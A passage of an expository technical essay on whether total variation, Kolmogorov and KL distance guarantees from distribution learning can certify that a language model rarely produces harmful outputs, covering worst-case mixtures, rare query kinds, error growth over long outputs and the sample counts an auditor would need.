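# Total variation guarantees and the probability of rare harmful outputs

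## Learning a distribution from samples, and the harm probability to be certified

Distribution learning theory studies how well an algorithm can reconstruct an unknown probability distribution from a limited number of samples. A typical result guarantees that, with high probability, the algorithm outputs a distribution within a small distance of the true one. Such guarantees might carry over to safety, because a language model is itself a probability distribution over texts, fitted to samples. If a model is close to a distribution that hardly ever produces anything harmful, the model may hardly ever do so either. Whether this inference works depends on which distance the guarantee uses and how rare harmful outputs have to be.

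Harmful outputs have to be very rare in a widely used system. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful output, produces one harmful output a day on average. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. At a billion queries a day, the same rate means about a thousand harmful outputs a day.

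### What the number refers to

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it returns a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure draws one token, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. Every complete answer x to a query c therefore has a definite probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

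P(x | c) = P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | c, x₁) · P(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂) · …

The probabilities of all possible answers make up the model's output distribution for that query. An event is any set of outputs, such as all answers longer than 200 words, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs in it.

The harmful set is one such event. Nobody can list every text in it, so in practice a judge defines it. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) accept as a judge anything that labels a text harmful or harmless, such as a blacklist of tokens, a trained classifier or a human moderator. They require that a harmful text stay harmful whatever follows it. This simplifies the mathematics but is a little crude, because an answer that opens with a scam email and then takes it apart as a warning would count as harmful from its first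 paragraph on. Angell and colleagues use a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. Changing the threshold would change the harmful set and therefore the harm probability.

The harm probability is the probability that a model's output falls in the harmful set, for a stated distribution of queries and a stated way of sampling. Both papers define it for a single query. The general case is the average over queries c, weighted by how often each one comes up:

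harm probability = Σ_c (probability of query c) × (probability that the answer to c is harmful)

One can also treat query and answer together as a single outcome, and then everything below about events and distances applies without change.

The definition of the harm probability should include the sampling method, which can change the probability a good deal. Temperature, for example, sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt, they saw no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) lists what has to stay fixed between certification and deployment: the model's weights, the decoding procedure, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's query) and the distribution of prompts. If any of these changes, there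 is a new harm probability to certify.

### The 1994 learning model

The standard framework for learning distributions comes from *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994). The paper adapts Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model, in which an algorithm learns to classify from labelled examples, to the case where the examples have no labels and the algorithm learns the distribution that generated them.

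Outcomes are strings of n bits, drawn from an unknown target distribution D. The learner knows in advance a class that contains D, such as all the distributions that a certain kind of small circuit can produce. It can request independent draws from D, each taking one unit of time, and it is given an accuracy ε and a confidence parameter δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a hypothesis, the learned distribution, whose error is at most ε. The δ allows for unlucky runs in which the draws misrepresent D. The running time must be at most polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. The class is efficiently learnable if one algorithm meets these requirements for every distribution in it.

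The hypothesis can be represented as a generator or an evaluator. A generator takes random bits and returns a string drawn from the hypothesized distribution. An evaluator takes a string and returns its probability under that distribution.

Kearns and colleagues measured error by KL divergence, while much of the later work uses total variation. De, Long and Servedio (2018), in *Learning Sums of Independent Random Variables with Sparse Collective Support*, describe a standard version in which the learner must, with probability at least 9/10, output an efficiently samplable hypothesis within total variation distance ε of the target. They say the 1994 paper "essentially introduced" this version. The two versions are closely related, but a claim that a class "is learnable" doesn't specify how strong the guarantee is unless it names the distance.

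### Three distances and their order

Let P and Q be two distributions over the same outcomes. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance runs from 0 to 1. The two forms agree because the event whose probability differs most between P and Q is the set of all outcomes likelier under P than under Q. Gibbs and Su (2002) note in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* that some authors leave out the factor of one half, so a published bound may need halving before use. They also describe the distance in terms of drawing one output from P and one from Q, with the randomness shared so that the outputs match as often as possible. The distance is the probability that the two outputs still differ. At a distance of 0.01, the outputs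 of two models sampled this way would differ on average once in a hundred runs.

The Kolmogorov distance applies only once outputs sit on a number line. Let F(t) and G(t) be the probabilities that P and Q give to values up to t. Then

K(P, Q) = max over t of |F(t) − G(t)|

*Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) treats total variation and Kolmogorov distance as the same maximum taken over different collections of events. Total variation uses all measurable events, while Kolmogorov distance uses only events of the form "at most t". Texts have no natural place on a number line, so the Kolmogorov distance between two distributions over texts depends on how each text is assigned a number, such as its length or a judge's harm score.

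KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, taken under the first distribution:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

KL(P ‖ Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and has no upper limit. It is infinite whenever P gives positive probability to an outcome that has probability zero under Q. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. With logarithms to base 2, it is the average number of extra bits per sample needed to encode draws from P with a code designed for Q. It also suits language models, because the usual training loss, the average of −log Q(x) over samples from P, differs from KL(P ‖ Q) only by a term that does not depend on the model.

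With natural logarithms, the three line up like this:

K(P, Q) ≤ TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P ‖ Q) / 2)

The first inequality holds because Kolmogorov distance is a maximum over fewer events. The second is Pinsker's inequality, which Gibbs and Su write as 2·TV² ≤ KL. The 1994 guarantee in KL divergence therefore also gives one in total variation, but because of the square root, the bound on total variation shrinks more slowly than the KL divergence. A KL divergence of 0.02 guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.1, and lowering that bound to 0.01 requires a KL divergence of 0.0002, which is a hundred times smaller.

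Neither inequality has a general converse. The distribution of the number of heads in n coin tosses, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, approaches the bell curve in Kolmogorov distance as n grows. But Gibbs and Su note that the total variation distance is 1 for every n, because the count takes finitely many values, which together have probability zero under a continuous curve. For the other inequality, *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2015) states that no general upper bound on KL divergence in terms of total variation exists. For example, if P is uniform over a million outcomes and Q is uniform over all but one of them, their total variation distance is one in a million, but KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite.

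Total variation adds up the discrepancies between two distributions, regardless of which outcomes they occur on. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions with the uniform distribution on ten outcomes. The first puts 0.6 on one outcome and 0.1 on each of four others, and the second puts 0.2 on each of five outcomes. Both are at total variation distance 0.5 from uniform, but their KL divergences from it are about 1.08 and 0.69.

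### Exact copies without computable probabilities

A learner can meet the strictest standard, zero KL divergence, and still be unable to compute the probability of a given outcome. Kearns and colleagues showed this with a class of simple circuits. The input bits are fair coin flips, and each of the n output bits is the OR of at most k input bits, so it equals 1 if any of those inputs does. Output bits can be correlated because they may share inputs.

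The paper gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for fixed k, observes only the outputs, and recovers the wiring exactly, up to the names of the inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. A gate with j inputs outputs 0 only when all j of them are 0, which has probability 2⁻ʲ, so the algorithm can find j from how often the gate outputs 0. Two gates with two inputs each are both 0 with probability 1/16 if they share no input, 1/8 if they share one, and 1/4 if they share both. For larger groups of gates, the frequency with which all of them output 0 likewise gives the number of distinct inputs to the group. The algorithm uses these numbers to work out the overlaps and rebuild the circuit gate by gate.

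For k of 3 or more, however, computing the probability of one specified output string is #P-hard in the worst case. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, which has no known efficient algorithm. The proof takes a formula whose clauses all have the form "xᵢ or xⱼ" and encodes it as an output string of such a circuit. The string's probability equals 2⁻ˡ times the fraction of truth assignments that satisfy the formula, where l is the number of possible clauses, so anyone who could compute the probability could count the satisfying assignments. Drawing samples from the copy does not help, because even with a modest number of variables the string is too improbable to turn up.

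Conversely, *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) describes a construction by Naor in which anyone can compute the probability of a given outcome, but producing a new valid outcome requires inverting a cryptographic function. Practical systems also differ in whether they provide samples, probabilities or both. Generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators, produce samples but no probabilities. Autoregressive models, which include nearly all large language models, provide both.

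A language model is a generator, and anyone with access to its next-token probabilities can also use it as an evaluator, multiplying them to get the probability of any single text. But the harm probability is the sum of the probabilities of an enormous number of texts. In an example from *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025), finding the exact probability that a text of T tokens ends in the word "love" requires summing over roughly |V|ᵀ texts, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a text length of 100 tokens, that is about 10⁵⁰⁰ texts.

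Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that computing the sum is #P-hard in general, even when every next-token probability is easy to compute and the set contains all texts of one particular length and no others. Given a logical formula with m variables, they build a model whose first m tokens are fair coin flips, read as truth values. If these values satisfy the formula, the model ends the text at once. Otherwise it adds one filler token and then ends. The total probability of the shorter texts is then the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula.

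This worst-case result applies to exact computation, for models constructed to make that computation hard, so it may still be possible to estimate the total by sampling. The probabilities of single texts can also give a lower bound on the harm probability, which Nazeri and colleagues compute by adding up the probabilities of the harmful texts that their search finds. A safety certificate has to be an upper bound, though, so it must also account for all the texts that nobody has examined.

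### The developer's reading and the auditor's reading

The 1994 model has a target distribution and a learned distribution. It is not obvious which of the two an AI system corresponds to.

In the developer's reading, the target is a source of safe text and the learned distribution is the model. The developer knows or assumes that the target's harm probability is zero or close to it, and wants to infer that the model's is small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this situation for false statements. It divides plausible texts into a set E of errors and a set V of valid texts, assumes a training distribution p with p(E) = 0, and defines the error rate of the trained model p̂ as p̂(E). E can be any set, so it can also stand for harmful texts.

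Clean data do not force p̂(E) to zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on it:

p̂(E) ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − (a calibration term)

The misclassification rate comes from using the model's own probabilities to sort valid texts from random errors. The bound is strong when the facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, one should expect the freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound may be very weak for harmful text, because the lower bound falls to zero where sorting is easy, and bomb instructions are easier to tell from a recipe than a wrong birthday is from a right one. So the result shows that a model can err after learning from perfect data, but not that it will produce harmful text at any particular rate.

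The developer's reading also requires a target distribution that we have reason to consider safe. Real training corpora contain harmful text, and developers change the model in post-training, after it has learned to approximate a corpus, so even a very tight guarantee of closeness to the raw corpus would help little.

For an auditor, the target is the deployed model, whose harm probability is unknown. The auditor draws samples from the model and constructs an approximation to study. The difficulty is that the target must belong to a known class. Kearns and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, on which modern cryptography relies), then no efficient algorithm can learn every distribution that polynomial-size circuits generate, even if the algorithm only has to output a generator. A language model with its sampling procedure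 is a circuit of this general kind, so the auditor has to assume that the target has some further structure.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, assume that the model has low logit rank, which they find is approximately true of real models. Logit rank is the rank of a table with a row for each possible beginning of a text, a column for each possible continuation, and the model's log-probabilities, suitably centred, as entries. The rank is low if every row is a linear combination of a small number d of basis rows. Samples alone are still not enough for efficient learning, because models of rank 2 can encode the "noisy parity" problem, which researchers widely believe to be intractable. The paper therefore lets the learner submit any beginning of a text and receive the log-probabilities of the next token, as many commercial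 interfaces allow. With such queries, a polynomial-time algorithm outputs a samplable distribution within a small total variation distance of the model.

This is probably the closest result to a theorem that an auditor could use on language models, but it does not yet cover the models that motivated it. The proof requires the error of the rank-d approximation to shrink like 1/d raised to some large constant power. Golowich and colleagues measured the error in OLMo2-1b, a small open model, and it shrank like 1/d to the power of about 0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank about a thousand times higher. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on the tiny story-writing model Tinystories-8M, learned to produce readable fragments about a baby bear.

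An auditor who can draw samples might also skip learning the distribution and have a judge count the harmful samples. Learning the whole distribution provides far more information than the auditor needs, and presumably requires more resources.

Total variation and Kolmogorov distance are symmetric, so a bound in either means the same thing for developer and auditor. KL divergence is asymmetric. The 1994 convention puts the target first, so the divergence is infinite whenever the learned distribution gives zero probability to something the target can produce. This is useful for an auditor, because a copy that leaves out some of the model's possible outputs can never pass. For a developer, the divergence does not become infinite merely because the model gives some probability to texts absent from the safe data.

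## What total variation and Kolmogorov bounds say about a rare event

### The additive bound

The harmful set H is an event, so the probabilities that two distributions give to it can't differ by more than their total variation distance. If TV(P, Q) ≤ ε, then

P(H) − ε ≤ Q(H) ≤ P(H) + ε

The right-hand inequality is the additive bound. It holds for every harmful set at once, so one can learn the distribution without first listing the harmful texts or even defining harm.

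The bound also holds when the judge is noisy, such as a language model that may label the same text harmful on one run and harmless on the next. *Online Ordinal Problems* (2022) lists as a standard property of total variation that no mapping, even a random one, can increase it. The probability that such a judge flags an output therefore still differs by at most ε between P and Q. Bounds on total variation also add along a chain of distributions. If a curated corpus is within 0.002 of an ideal safe source, and a model is within 0.003 of the corpus, then the model is within 0.005 of the source.

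A bound of ε is less useful for a rare event because ε can be much larger than P(H). Suppose ε = 0.01. If P(H) is 30%, then Q(H) lies between 29% and 31%, which is a useful range. If P(H) is one in a million, Q(H) lies between zero and about 1%, and the upper end is about ten thousand times P(H).

A simple mixture reaches the upper end. Take a distribution P that never produces anything harmful, and pick one harmful text h. Let Q draw from P with probability 1 − ε and output h with probability ε:

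Q = (1 − ε) · P + ε · (always h)

Compared with P, Q gives the text h ε more probability and all the other texts together ε less. Half the sum of the absolute differences is ε, so TV(P, Q) = ε. The probability of harm rises from 0 to ε, which is the most the additive bound allows, so no argument from total variation alone can improve that bound.

With ε = 0.01, a billion queries to Q produce ten million harmful outputs on average, while P produces none. To guarantee an average of at most one harmful output per billion queries, ε would have to be 10⁻⁹.

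The mixture is a worst case, and a real learning algorithm probably wouldn't make its errors this way. Most of the discrepancy between a language model and its training source is presumably in word choice, length and formatting, in which case the harm probability could be far below ε. But the guarantee doesn't show where the discrepancy lies. Anyone who wants to argue that it lies in harmless places needs separate evidence about harmful outputs, and their conclusion would depend mostly on that evidence. A multiplicative bound, which limits Q(H) to a fixed factor times P(H), would rule the mixture out, but it requires a stronger distance.

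### What the developer and the auditor can conclude

In the developer's reading, P is the safe source and Q is the trained model. The model's harm probability is at most the source's harm probability plus ε. Once the source's harm probability is far below ε, cleaning the data further barely lowers this bound, though it may well make the model safer. If ε is 0.01, for example, reducing the source's harm probability from one in a million to zero lowers the bound only from 0.010001 to 0.01.

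In the auditor's reading, P is the deployed model and Q is the copy that the auditor has learned from it. The inequality now runs the other way:

P(H) ≤ Q(H) + ε

Suppose the copy is simple enough that the auditor can prove it never produces a harmful output. The auditor can still only guarantee that the deployed model produces one with probability at most ε. The earlier mixture shows why if we swap the roles. The deployed model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and the copy never does, yet the two are within 0.01 of each other. Studying the copy more closely can't reveal the harmful behaviour because the copy doesn't have it.

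Both conclusions also depend on the confidence parameter δ. A learner that succeeds with probability 9/10 has a one-in-ten chance of producing an output further than ε from the target, and in that case the theorem does not limit the harm probability. Averaged over repeated runs of the learner, the harm probability is guaranteed only to be at most the source's plus ε plus δ. Reducing δ takes far fewer additional samples than reducing ε. Daskalakis, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2011), in *Learning transformed product distributions*, state their results for a success probability of 9/10 and note that a general δ multiplies the number of samples only by a factor of order log(1/δ).

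### Kolmogorov distance and the choice of a score

Suppose a judge gives each output a harm score, and the Kolmogorov distance between the score distributions under P and Q is at most ε. Then the cumulative probabilities F(t) and G(t) differ by at most ε at every t. The probabilities of a score above t, 1 − F(t) and 1 − G(t), therefore also differ by at most ε.

This covers the common case in which "harmful" means "scores above a threshold". Angell and colleagues' threshold of 0.75, for example, is equivalent to a score above 0.5, the next step down on their scale. For that event, a guarantee in Kolmogorov distance gives the same additive bound as one in total variation and is easier to obtain. De and colleagues describe learning in Kolmogorov distance as "relatively easy" for any distribution over the integers, and total variation as the "more demanding" of the two.

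The bound doubles for an interval of scores. The probability of a score above a and at most b is F(b) − F(a), and the errors in the two terms can have opposite signs, so the total error can reach 2ε. Suppose half of P's outputs score 0.25 and half score 0.75, while Q puts 49% on each of these scores and 2% on 0.5. The Kolmogorov distance is 0.01, but the probability of a score of exactly 0.5 differs by 0.02. An auditor might care about these borderline outputs, since a slightly stricter judge would count them as harmful.

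A set made up of k separate intervals can have an error of up to 2kε. For an arbitrary set, k may be as large as the number of possible scores, and the bound is then too large to be useful.

In an extreme case, two distributions can be very close in Kolmogorov distance even though one never produces a harmful output and the other always does. Let P be uniform on the N even numbers 2, 4, …, 2N, and let Q be uniform on the N odd numbers 1, 3, …, 2N − 1. If odd numbers stand for harmful outputs, the probability of harm is 0 under P and 1 under Q. At each odd number 2j − 1, the cumulative probability is j/N under Q and (j − 1)/N under P, a gap of 1/N. At the next even number, both are j/N. The Kolmogorov distance is the largest gap, 1/N, which is one in a million when N is a million. The total variation distance is 1, because P and Q have no outcome in common.

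How much a Kolmogorov guarantee tells us about harm depends on the score it uses. If the score has little to do with harm, the Kolmogorov distance can be small even when two models differ greatly in how often they produce harmful outputs. This can happen with a score as ordinary as text length, not only with an artificial one in which safe and harmful outputs alternate. Suppose one model refuses every request for a poison recipe and another complies with every one, and their answers have the same distribution of lengths. If the score is length, the Kolmogorov distance between the models is zero.

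Under extra assumptions, a bound on Kolmogorov distance can also give a bound on total variation distance. Daskalakis and colleagues describe a method that depends on how often two distributions cross, meaning how many times the distribution with the higher probability changes along the number line. If they cross only a few times, the outcomes more likely under Q form only a few intervals, so the interval bound also limits the total variation distance. This works when one distribution is the number of heads from coins with different biases and the other is the number of heads from coins that all share one bias. When the paper appeared, no such bound was known for two sets of coins with arbitrary biases. The even and odd distributions cross at every step, so the argument gives no useful bound for them.

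De and colleagues instead use shift invariance, the property that a distribution barely changes when every value moves up by one. Adding a shift-invariant random number to two distributions that are close in Kolmogorov distance can make them close in total variation. In the even and odd example, adding an independent whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to 1,000 to both sides reduces the total variation distance from 1 to at most 1/1,000. But the added number also makes exactly half of P's outcomes odd, so the two distributions give harm similar probabilities only because the noise has erased the difference between harmful and harmless outcomes.

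Kolmogorov distance also does not reflect how bad an output is. Gibbs and Su point out that it stays the same under any increasing one-to-one transformation of the number line. If a judge raised the score for the worst outputs from 1 to 1,000,000 and left the other scores alone, the distance between two models would not change.

### Rare kinds of query

A bound of ε across all queries can be much weaker for the queries that matter. Let M be the set of queries of one kind, such as questions about toxic chemicals, and let m be its probability. Assume that the same users query both systems, so that m is the same for P and Q. "The query is in M and the answer is harmful" is a single event, and its probability differs by at most ε between the two. Dividing by m gives the bound for queries of that kind:

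|P(H | M) − Q(H | M)| ≤ ε / m

*Locality Bounds for Sampling Hamming Slices* (2024) gives a general version, in which the total variation distance after conditioning on any event E is at most 2ε/Q(E). It also applies when the two distributions give E different probabilities, as they might if E is "the answer contains computer code".

With ε = 0.01 and a kind of query that makes up 5% of traffic, the error can reach 0.2. If the kind makes up 0.1% of traffic, the formula gives 10, which doesn't restrict a probability at all. If Q copies a perfectly safe P on every query outside M and answers every query inside M harmfully, the total variation distance between them is m. A guarantee of 0.01 therefore allows a model to answer every question about toxic chemicals harmfully, as long as such questions make up no more than 1% of the total.

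Another way to see this is to write the distance as an average. When both systems face the same queries,

TV(P, Q) = Σ_c (probability of query c) × TV(P(· | c), Q(· | c))

An average distance of 0.01 across queries allows up to 10% of queries to have a distance of 0.1, or up to 1% to have a distance of 1. It does not limit the distance for any particular query unless that query is common. This matters because harmful outputs are likely to cluster on certain kinds of query, and a person who wants a harmful output can choose what to ask.

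### Long outputs and long tasks

Developers train language models one token at a time, so it is natural to measure closeness per token too. Small errors per token can add up to a large error over a whole answer. A lemma in *Testing Graph Clusterability* (2018) shows that the total variation distance for a two-step process is at most the distance for the first step plus the distance for the second step, averaged over first steps drawn from P. Applying this lemma repeatedly shows that the distance over T tokens is at most the sum of the T average per-token distances.

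If each token contributes 0.00001 to the bound, an answer of 1,000 tokens may be off by up to 0.01. If each contributes 0.001, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

This growth can be real and need not come from loose mathematics. Suppose P is safe, and Q matches it except that at every token Q has a probability η of starting a harmful passage. Once it has started one, the answer counts as harmful whatever follows. The harm probability after T tokens is

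1 − (1 − η)ᵀ

For η = 0.00001 and T = 1,000 this is 0.00995, almost exactly the sum. For η = 0.001 it is about 63%.

The steps can also be the actions of an agent. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, study simulated robots that have to reach a goal without entering unsafe regions. Before each action, a "shield" runs a learned model of the environment forward several times and estimates the probability that the robot will stay safe for the next n steps. If the estimate is too low, a more cautious backup policy takes over. The paper proves that the estimate is within ε of the truth, with high probability, if enough simulated runs are available and if, in every state, the KL divergence between the real next-step distribution and the learned one is at most

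ε² / (2n²)

In the proof, Pinsker's inequality is used to show that this bound on the KL divergence limits the total variation distance per step to ε/(2n). Over n steps the errors add up to at most ε/2, which leaves the other ε/2 for error from the randomness of the simulated runs. With 100 steps, the KL divergence in each state has to be below 5 × 10⁻⁹ for ε = 0.01, and below 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for ε equal to one in a million. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption "quite strong" and say that it may hold only once the agent has explored the whole state space sufficiently, though closeness in the states relevant to safety might be enough.

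Their experiments show that an agent can be covered by such a theorem and still be far from safe. On one navigation task, the three shielded versions committed between about 9,400 and 13,900 safety violations over a million frames of training, compared with about 25,000 for the unshielded baseline. That is a large improvement, but the violations were still far from rare. The counts include early training, when the learned model of the environment was still poor.

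Total variation is a wasteful way to add up errors over steps. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, use the fact that KL divergence obeys an exact chain rule: the divergence between two distributions over whole sequences equals the sum of the average per-token divergences. One can therefore add up the KL divergences first and apply Pinsker's inequality once, at the end. If every step contributes at most κ, then

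TV over T steps ≤ √(T · κ / 2)

whereas applying Pinsker's inequality at each step and then adding gives T · √(κ/2). For 100 steps the first bound is ten times smaller. In Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem, the same change would relax the requirement from ε²/(2n²) to ε²/(2n). The error bound still grows with length, but as the square root of it.

Under one important condition, it need not grow at all. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure error by Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities and is never smaller than total variation. They recall an earlier result for the case where the target belongs to the class of models that the learner can choose from. If the class contains |Π| models and the learner fits one of them to n whole sequences by next-token prediction, then with probability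 at least 1 − δ

(Hellinger distance)² ≤ 2 · log(|Π| / δ) / n

The guarantee doesn't depend on the length of the sequences. With n and the size of the class fixed, it is as good for answers of 10,000 tokens as for answers of ten.

When the model class does not contain the target, however, next-token prediction can pick a model much further from the target than the best one available. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the best model can be within Hellinger distance ε of the target while the selected model's squared distance is of order ε² times the sequence length H. If the best model is within 0.001 and the sequences have 1,000 tokens, the selected model may be at a distance of about 0.03, up to a constant factor. They also prove that no training objective that adds up a loss for each token can avoid growth of this order in the worst case. A different estimator can avoid it in principle, but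 it is computationally impractical. The class probably does not contain the target for real language models, since a network of limited size can hardly represent the distribution of all internet text exactly.

Xu and colleagues get a more favorable result by measuring error in KL divergence. They assume a limit on how far any model in the class can underestimate a token's probability. Under that assumption, they show that next-token prediction achieves a divergence of at most a length-independent constant times the best model's, plus a sampling error that grows in proportion to length and shrinks as the number of training sequences grows. They attribute the growth that Rohatgi and colleagues found in the approximation factor to the choice of distance. The result is a gain for learning theory but helps less with safety, because the best model's own divergence is a sum over tokens, so a constant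 multiple of it will usually still be larger for longer outputs.

Errors also accumulate over separate answers. A lemma in *Locality Bounds for Sampling Hamming Slices* implies that if two distributions are at total variation distance at least ε, then batches of s independent draws from each are at a distance of at least

1 − 2 · exp(−ε² s / 2)

For ε = 0.01 and a batch of 100,000 answers, this is more than 0.98. Two models that look almost the same on a single answer can be very easy to tell apart from a day's worth of answers, so a small distance per answer gives little assurance about the worst answer of the day.

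### What total variation is good for

Total variation is a sensible default in learning theory because it limits how much the average of any bounded loss can differ between two distributions. Let L be a loss between 0 (a perfect output) and 1 (the worst possible). The average loss under P is the area under the curve P(L > t) as t goes from 0 to 1. At each t, L > t is an event, so its probability differs by at most ε between P and Q, and therefore the areas also differ by at most ε.

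Conversely, controlling every bounded loss means controlling every event, because any event can be turned into a loss that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. Lin (2022), in *How Does Independence Help Generalization?*, gives this equivalence as the reason for choosing total variation. A small Kolmogorov distance between two distributions of a single score, on the same scale, controls the average of that score but not the averages of other scores.

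With a total variation bound of ε, a developer can learn a distribution once and use it later to evaluate losses nobody had thought of at the time. The bound also helps with choosing between designs. Suppose an auditor tests a thousand output filters on a learned copy, using a loss that penalizes both harmful answers and needless refusals. Every filter's average loss on the copy is within ε of its average loss on the deployed model. The filter that does best on the copy therefore has an average loss on the deployed model within 2ε of the lowest among the thousand, even though the auditor picked it after seeing all the results.

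Total variation can also directly certify that the probability of harm is acceptable, if ε is small enough. If the tolerated probability is τ, the additive bound is sufficient whenever P(H) + ε ≤ τ. Suppose an internal tool answers 1,000 questions a week, the harm is a rude reply, and the company accepts one in a hundred. If the source has a rate of 0.001 and the distance is 0.002, the rate of rude replies is at most 0.003. That is an average of at most three a week, when the company accepts ten.

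An extremely small total variation distance ε would cover even a very large deployment. One can sample two models jointly so that their answers to a query differ with probability ε, so the probability that any answer differs over s independent queries is at most sε. For ε = 10⁻¹² and a billion queries, this bound is one in a thousand. The obstacle is the number of samples needed to guarantee such a small ε.

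### Why a bounded average can hide a catastrophe

A model's average loss of 0.001 could mean that every answer has a trivial flaw worth 0.001, or that 999 answers in every thousand are perfect and the remaining one is as bad as an answer can be. Most people would deploy the first model and not the second, but the average doesn't distinguish between them. Knowing only that two models' average losses are within 0.001 of each other doesn't distinguish these cases either.

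If a loss can reach B instead of 1, the error in its average can reach Bε. Suppose a rude reply has a loss of 1 and an answer that helps someone carry out a mass poisoning has a loss of a million. With ε = 0.001, the average loss per answer is then uncertain by as much as 1,000. Rescaling the losses to a millionth and 1 reduces the possible error to 0.001, but that still allows one in every thousand answers to help with a mass poisoning.

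When a loss has no upper limit, total variation may give no control over its average. Gibbs and Su repeat an example from the probabilist Richard Dudley, in which a quantity equals n with probability 1/n and is 0 otherwise. If that quantity is a loss, its total variation distance from a loss that is always 0 is 1/n, which goes to zero as n grows, but its average is 1 for every n. When n is a million, the entire expected loss comes from an outcome with a one-in-a-million probability.

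## How many samples it takes to certify a small rate

Suppose an auditor wants 95% confidence that a model's harm probability is at most one in a million. The auditor can draw independent answers to independently drawn queries, and a judge labels every answer correctly, which real audits can't assume. Counting harmful answers takes about 3 million samples. Learning the distribution of a harm score to the same accuracy takes about 1.8 trillion, and learning the distribution over whole texts in total variation takes more than anyone could draw.

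### Counting harmful answers

If the harm probability is p, the probability that n independent answers are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the auditor certifies the rate p₀ only if all n answers are harmless. A model whose true rate is above p₀ then gets a certificate with probability below (1 − p₀)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p₀) ≈ 3 / p₀

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p₀) is about −p₀ when p₀ is small. For one in a million, the exact answer is 2,995,731 samples. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three: after n trials without an event, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the event's probability. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more general formula to clinical researchers, which works at any confidence level. The 3 becomes ln(1/δ), which is 4.6 for 99% confidence and only 13.8 for a one-in-a-million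 risk of a wrong certificate.

Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that no trial participant experienced. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they also use it to assign a frequency to side effects that appear only after a drug reaches the market. This can make these side effects look more common than they are, because 3/n is an upper limit and not an estimate. The rule also works for subgroups, where n is the subgroup's size. If 5% of the auditor's 3 million answers are to chemistry questions, the bound for those questions is one in 50,000.

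If some answers are harmful, the auditor can use the exact binomial bound. After k harmful answers in n samples, this is the value of p at which k or fewer would occur with probability 5%:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (n choose i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

For large n and small k, the bound is about 4.74/n after one harmful answer, 6.30/n after two and 17/n after ten. An auditor who wants to certify a rate of one in a million while tolerating one harmful answer therefore needs 4.74 million samples, and has to decide this in advance. If the auditor plans for 3 million, sees one harmful answer and then extends the test to 4.74 million, a model with a rate of one in a million gets two chances to pass, and the probability of a wrong certificate rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

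The queries have to be independent too. Drawing 1,000 answers to each of 3,000 queries also produces 3 million answers. But if one query in a million always triggers a harmful answer, the 3,000 queries have only about a 0.3% chance of including such a query.

### Learning everything

To cover every threshold on a harm score at once, the auditor can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For each t, the learned cumulative distribution is simply the fraction of the n samples that score at most t. As Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, states the inequality,

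P(Kolmogorov distance > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

This holds for any distribution on the number line, however many values the score can take. If no sampled answer scores above the harm threshold, and the Kolmogorov distance is at most ε, then the true probability of such a score is at most ε. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2ε²) ≈ 3.69 / (2ε²)

When ε is one in a million, n is about 1.84 trillion, roughly 600,000 times as many samples as the direct test requires.

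Total variation covers every event. With k possible outcomes there are 2ᵏ events, and one of Canonne's proofs handles them one at a time. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample frequency of a single event exceeds its true probability by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). The probability that this happens for at least one event is at most 2ᵏ times as large. To keep it below δ, it is enough that

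n ≥ (k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

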